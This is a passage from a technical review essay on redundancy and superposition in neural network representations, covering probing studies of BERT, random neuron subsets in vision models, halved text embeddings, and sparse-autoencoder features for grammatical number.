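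The surplus and the shortage are therefore compatible. Dalvi and colleagues measured the surplus for individual tasks, whereas the shortage that Elhage and colleagues described concerns everything the network represents. But high redundancy for single tasks is not evidence for superposition either, since both imaginary networks have it.

### What happens when the noise is not independent

The noise in BERT is not independent, if only because the residual stream copies each coordinate from layer to layer. The table compares the simple case with two others.

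| Random neurons | Independent noise | Each coordinate copied exactly 13 times | Noise shared between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 77 | 81% | 80% | 75% |
| 300 | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 83% |
| 9,984 | 100% | 99.7% | 84% |

With exact copying, the 9,984 neurons hold only 768 separate readings, and 300 random neurons cover about 251 of them. This costs little accuracy.

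Shared noise does more damage. In the last column, the noise of any two neurons has a correlation of 0.01, and it pushes them all towards the same answer. The accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(0.1\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+0.01(m-1)}}\right)$$

which never exceeds 84%, however many neurons the probe has. The word "series" might have this effect if it looked plural to every neuron in a sentence where it is singular. Adding neurons averages out their separate errors but not the error they have in common.

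Correlated noise is not always harmful. The probe can subtract the noise if it comes from another property with a different pattern across the neurons, as in the example with 100 properties.

Real neurons also differ in how well they separate two classes, so picking neurons by a good ranking should beat picking them at random. It did in BERT, but after Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe, the top 5% of neurons beat a random 5% by only 1.8 points on part-of-speech tagging.

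### Random subsets in vision models

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues picked random neurons from the last layer before the output in 30 pretrained vision models and trained a new linear probe on them for a different image task. In ResNet50, a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image classification test. Different random subsets did almost equally well.

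The next table gives the share of neurons that one can discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

As with BERT and ELMo, the models differ more in the share of neurons they need than in the number. On CIFAR-10, ViT S-16 needs about 115 neurons, and ResNet50 and VGG16 each need about 205. We would expect this from the calculation above, because the number needed depends on how strongly each neuron separates the classes, not on how many neurons the layer has. The calculation works less well for Flowers, where ViT S-16 needs about 190 neurons and ResNet50 about 1,640.

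To find the cause of the redundancy, Nanda and colleagues compared random sets of neurons with the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Random sets containing more than about 20% of the layer did roughly as well as the principal components. So a fairly small number of directions holds most of the information needed for these tasks, and nearly any large enough set of neurons captures those directions.

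Random neurons also did clearly better than random mixtures of all the neurons. If the layer's axes were arbitrary, the two should have done about equally well, so the axes probably matter here, unless the mixing made the probe harder to train.

Redundancy depended on the width of the layer. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with a narrower last layer, redundancy fell, and with only eight neurons the probe needed about 90% of them. Training with dropout or with a penalty on correlated neurons made almost no difference. This makes sense if each neuron carries a little of the same information, but would be surprising if redundant neurons were duplicates. When neurons have a correlation of only 0.01, the penalty has almost nothing to remove.

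The vision results are good evidence that information is spread out, but they don't point to a shortage of dimensions. ResNet50's last layer feeds only a linear classifier with 1,000 categories, which needs at most 999 directions, so the layer's 2,048 neurons provide more dimensions than the network's own task requires. By contrast, BERT's residual stream also has to supply every later block.

Nanda and colleagues also found that most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes. The BERT studies report accuracy averaged over all words, so a one-point drop in average accuracy could include a much larger drop on a rare tag.

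### Half of a text embedding

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for uses such as search. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders whose embeddings have between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. In each of ten trials, they removed a random half of the dimensions. On 12 classification datasets, the encoders kept 95% to 98% of their performance on average. On 14 retrieval datasets, they kept 87% to nearly 100%.

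They considered three known peculiarities of embeddings as causes:

- Anisotropy means that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of using the whole space.
- Dimensional collapse means that the dimensions are correlated, so the vectors vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions.
- Outlier dimensions, like those in BERT, might determine the results on their own.

To test anisotropy and collapse as explanations, Takeshita and colleagues trained BERT and another language model, T5, as text encoders and saved versions during training. Both anisotropy and collapse decreased as training went on, but the halved embeddings kept about the same share of their performance throughout. For T5, that share had correlations of 0.36 and −0.47 with two measures of anisotropy and 0.45 with the measure of collapse. Takeshita and colleagues considered these correlations too weak and rejected both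 explanations.

Rejecting these explanations seems premature. All three correlations have the sign the explanations predict, with more performance surviving when the embeddings were more crowded or correlated. The versions also differed so little that the test could hardly have detected a strong relationship. They kept between roughly 98% and 102% of performance, and the average correlation between dimensions stayed close to 0.09.

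Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found evidence for the explanations that Takeshita and colleagues rejected. Two of their models did almost as well on classification with 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the total, as with all of them. Retrieval and text similarity required more dimensions. The embeddings for classification and clustering were also more anisotropic and varied in fewer directions than those for retrieval and similarity. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared embeddings made for different tasks, which differ more than versions of one model do.

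The case against outlier dimensions is stronger. The six encoders had between 1 and 32 of them each. In five encoders, removing them had the same effect as removing ordinary dimensions, and in the sixth it slightly improved retrieval.

Takeshita and colleagues propose a different cause. They removed dimensions one at a time and found many "degrading dimensions," whose removal improved performance. In the encoder E5-large, 430 of 1,024 dimensions degraded classification. Removing a random half would then take out both helpful and harmful dimensions, and the effects would partly cancel.

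But removing any one dimension changed E5-large's score by only a few ten-thousandths. If every dimension contributes almost nothing, chance variation in the test data will make many removals look like improvements. Removing the degrading dimensions together did raise one encoder's performance, but apparently on the same data used to choose them. Takeshita and colleagues say the cause of these dimensions is unknown.

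The experiment most directly relevant to surplus and shortage removed half of the final vector in two language models, just before the model chooses its next token.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama 3.1 8B, half | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen 2.5 7B, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.1% | 58.0–58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, worked out in writing) | 76.4% | 0.9–1.4% | 76.6% | 1.1–4.5% |

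Half of the dimensions were enough for Qwen to choose between four answers, but not to write out a solution. Small errors accumulate over a long text. If halving the vector lowered the chance of a suitable token from 99.9% to 97%, the chance of 100 suitable tokens in a row would fall from 90% to 5%. Dimensions that look redundant in a classification task may therefore be necessary for the model's usual task of generating text.

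The results on a third test, SQuAD 2.0, are uninformative, even though the halved models appear to keep at least 96% of their performance. Every halved model scored exactly 50.07%, which is the share of questions in the test that have no answer, so a model that never answered would get the same score.

### The BERT results one by one

Superposition fits some of the BERT-era observations better than others, and each has at least one rival explanation.

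| Observation | What superposition predicts | Rival explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated neurons | Weak correlations between neurons that share features | Copying through the residual stream | Clustering the neurons of one layer at a time |
| Small sufficient sets | A few hundred neurons can be enough for one property | The other neurons are irrelevant, or the probe memorises words | Retraining on the discarded neurons, with control tasks |
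| Random subsets that do well | Each feature affects many neurons | Fewer features than dimensions, spread over many neurons | Probing one small subset for hundreds of properties |
| Focused properties | Important features get their own neurons | The label covers few distinct words, or the L1 penalty favours few neurons | Matching labels for frequency and vocabulary |
| Distributed properties | Features overlap across neurons | Rotated axes, or a property made up of several features | Finding one direction that the model uses for the whole property |
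| Neurons shared between properties | Features that rarely occur together share neurons | Related labels, or the way a probe assigns weights | Testing unrelated properties from different tasks |

Superposition does little to explain the correlated clusters. If two neurons share a feature that is active on 1% of words and raises both by 3 standard deviations, that feature alone gives them a correlation of only about 0.08. Many strong duplicates within a layer would be evidence against a shortage of space. BERT appears to have few such duplicates, since on the word tasks the clustering levels off near the width of one layer.

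Retraining the probe makes the small sufficient sets easier to interpret. In BERT, a probe trained on the lowest-ranked 5% of neurons came within 3 points of one trained on the top 5% on part-of-speech tagging. It should have failed if the neurons outside the small sets were irrelevant. The result fits a spread of information across neurons, with or without superposition, although the probe may also have memorised many of the words.

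The results on focused properties are mixed. In the toy model, the most important features tended to get neurons of their own. Determiners and the word "to" are so common that they would plausibly count as important. But interjections take few neurons despite being rare, and nouns and verbs take many despite being common. The prediction also concerns hidden units with their own nonlinearity, so MLP neurons would be a fairer test than BERT's output dimensions.

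Superposition could explain why part-of-speech tags share neurons, but the sharing doesn't show that a network is short of dimensions. A word has only one tag at a time, and the toy model gave opposite directions to features that never occur together. The 2018 translation model had a neuron that encoded two verb forms in opposite directions. However, a linear probe will give weight to such a neuron for both tags whether or not the network is short of dimensions. Durrani and colleagues also found less sharing in XLNet than in BERT, and a shortage of dimensions alone would not produce that difference because the two models have the same width.

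None of these studies tested superposition on BERT's own activations. One could do so by training probes for several hundred properties, including rare ones, on the same random subsets of a layer's neurons. If BERT has fewer features than dimensions, all the probes should perform as well as probes on the full layer once the subset is about as large as the number of features. If it has more, the probes for some properties should keep improving until the subset includes the whole layer. Larger probes can also memorise more, so the test would need control tasks at every subset size.

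### Is grammar more focused in SAE features?

If a grammatical property takes many neurons because features overlap, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should gather it into a few dictionary entries. The clearest example is number agreement in English. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP block of the six-layer model Pythia-70M. They looked for features that affect the choice between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "the men in the park". They measured the effect on many pairs of verbs, because a feature that matters only for "has" and "have" might concern tense instead of number.

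The plural features affect the model's output. Removing them from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it produce plural verbs. Similar experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

However, the model had several features for plural number. One seemed specific to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words separated the subject from the verb. Some marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them. A probe for plural nouns could use all of these, so it might need several neurons partly because "plural" corresponds to several different features in the model.

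Features for singular nouns had a weaker effect than those for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, much as English adds an ending to form "cats" but not "cat". This complicates any count of neurons per label, because a probe may recognise a singular noun mainly by the absence of plural features.

Other properties are split into even more features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 separate features for the word "the" in one layer of a published SAE. BERT uses few neurons for determiners, so this SAE divides a property that had looked focused.

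An SAE can also combine several properties in one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes one feature as covering Russian endings for case, number, gender and tense. The description may not be fully accurate, because the tokens listed with it include "Александ", which is the beginning of the name Alexander, not an ending.

SAE features need not match a linguist's categories. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares features with known pairings of a word and its position in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. Unsurprisingly, features from an ordinary SAE matched these pairings less well than features from an SAE trained to match them. A poor match could therefore be due to the choice of categories as well as to the SAE.

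The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues studied still uses dozens of features to encode nouns. Arora and colleagues needed roughly as many SAE features as MLP neurons for subject–verb agreement, so most of the gain in focus came from switching to MLP neurons, which doesn't require an SAE. The other SAE studies did not count how many neurons encode the same properties in the same layer, so they cannot show how much of the spread an SAE removes.

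### How researchers have connected the two subjects

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveyed the neuron studies about a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. It distinguishes neurons with one role from neurons with several, and single "focused neurons" from "group neurons" that represent a concept together. But it attributes redundancy to training choices such as dropout, which encourages a network to spread information out, and does not consider whether the network has too few dimensions for its features.

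Evidence that dropout increases redundancy comes from an earlier study of GloVe, a method that gives each word a fixed vector. GloVe trained without dropout had specialised neurons for word frequency, whereas GloVe trained with dropout encoded the same information more redundantly. In the vision results, however, the strength of dropout hardly mattered. Dropout may have more effect on whether single neurons specialise than on how well random subsets of neurons perform.

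Sajjad and colleagues also warn that a model may not follow human categories. Some properties could be distributed for this reason rather than because of superposition. If a model has no feature for "noun" but has separate features for many kinds of noun, a probe for nouns has to combine those features.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) group the neuron rankings of Dalvi, Durrani and their colleagues with the search for circuits, as attempts to locate behaviour in small parts of a model. In their account, the two communities formed separately because circuits researchers started in computer vision. These researchers turned to language models in 2021 without engaging much with the people already studying them, and for some time they published mainly on blogs and forums.

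Saphra and Wiegreffe link the two traditions through polysemanticity, which makes single neurons hard to interpret in both. They do not discuss whether superposition explains redundancy. They point out that SAEs share weaknesses with older probing methods. Both rely on the assumption that features are linear and sparse, and with either, researchers still have to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses those features.

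Nanda and colleagues come closer to connecting the two subjects. They compare their random subsets with the BERT results and cite the toy model on polysemantic neurons, but they treat the spread of information as a separate question and do not test whether there are more features than neurons.
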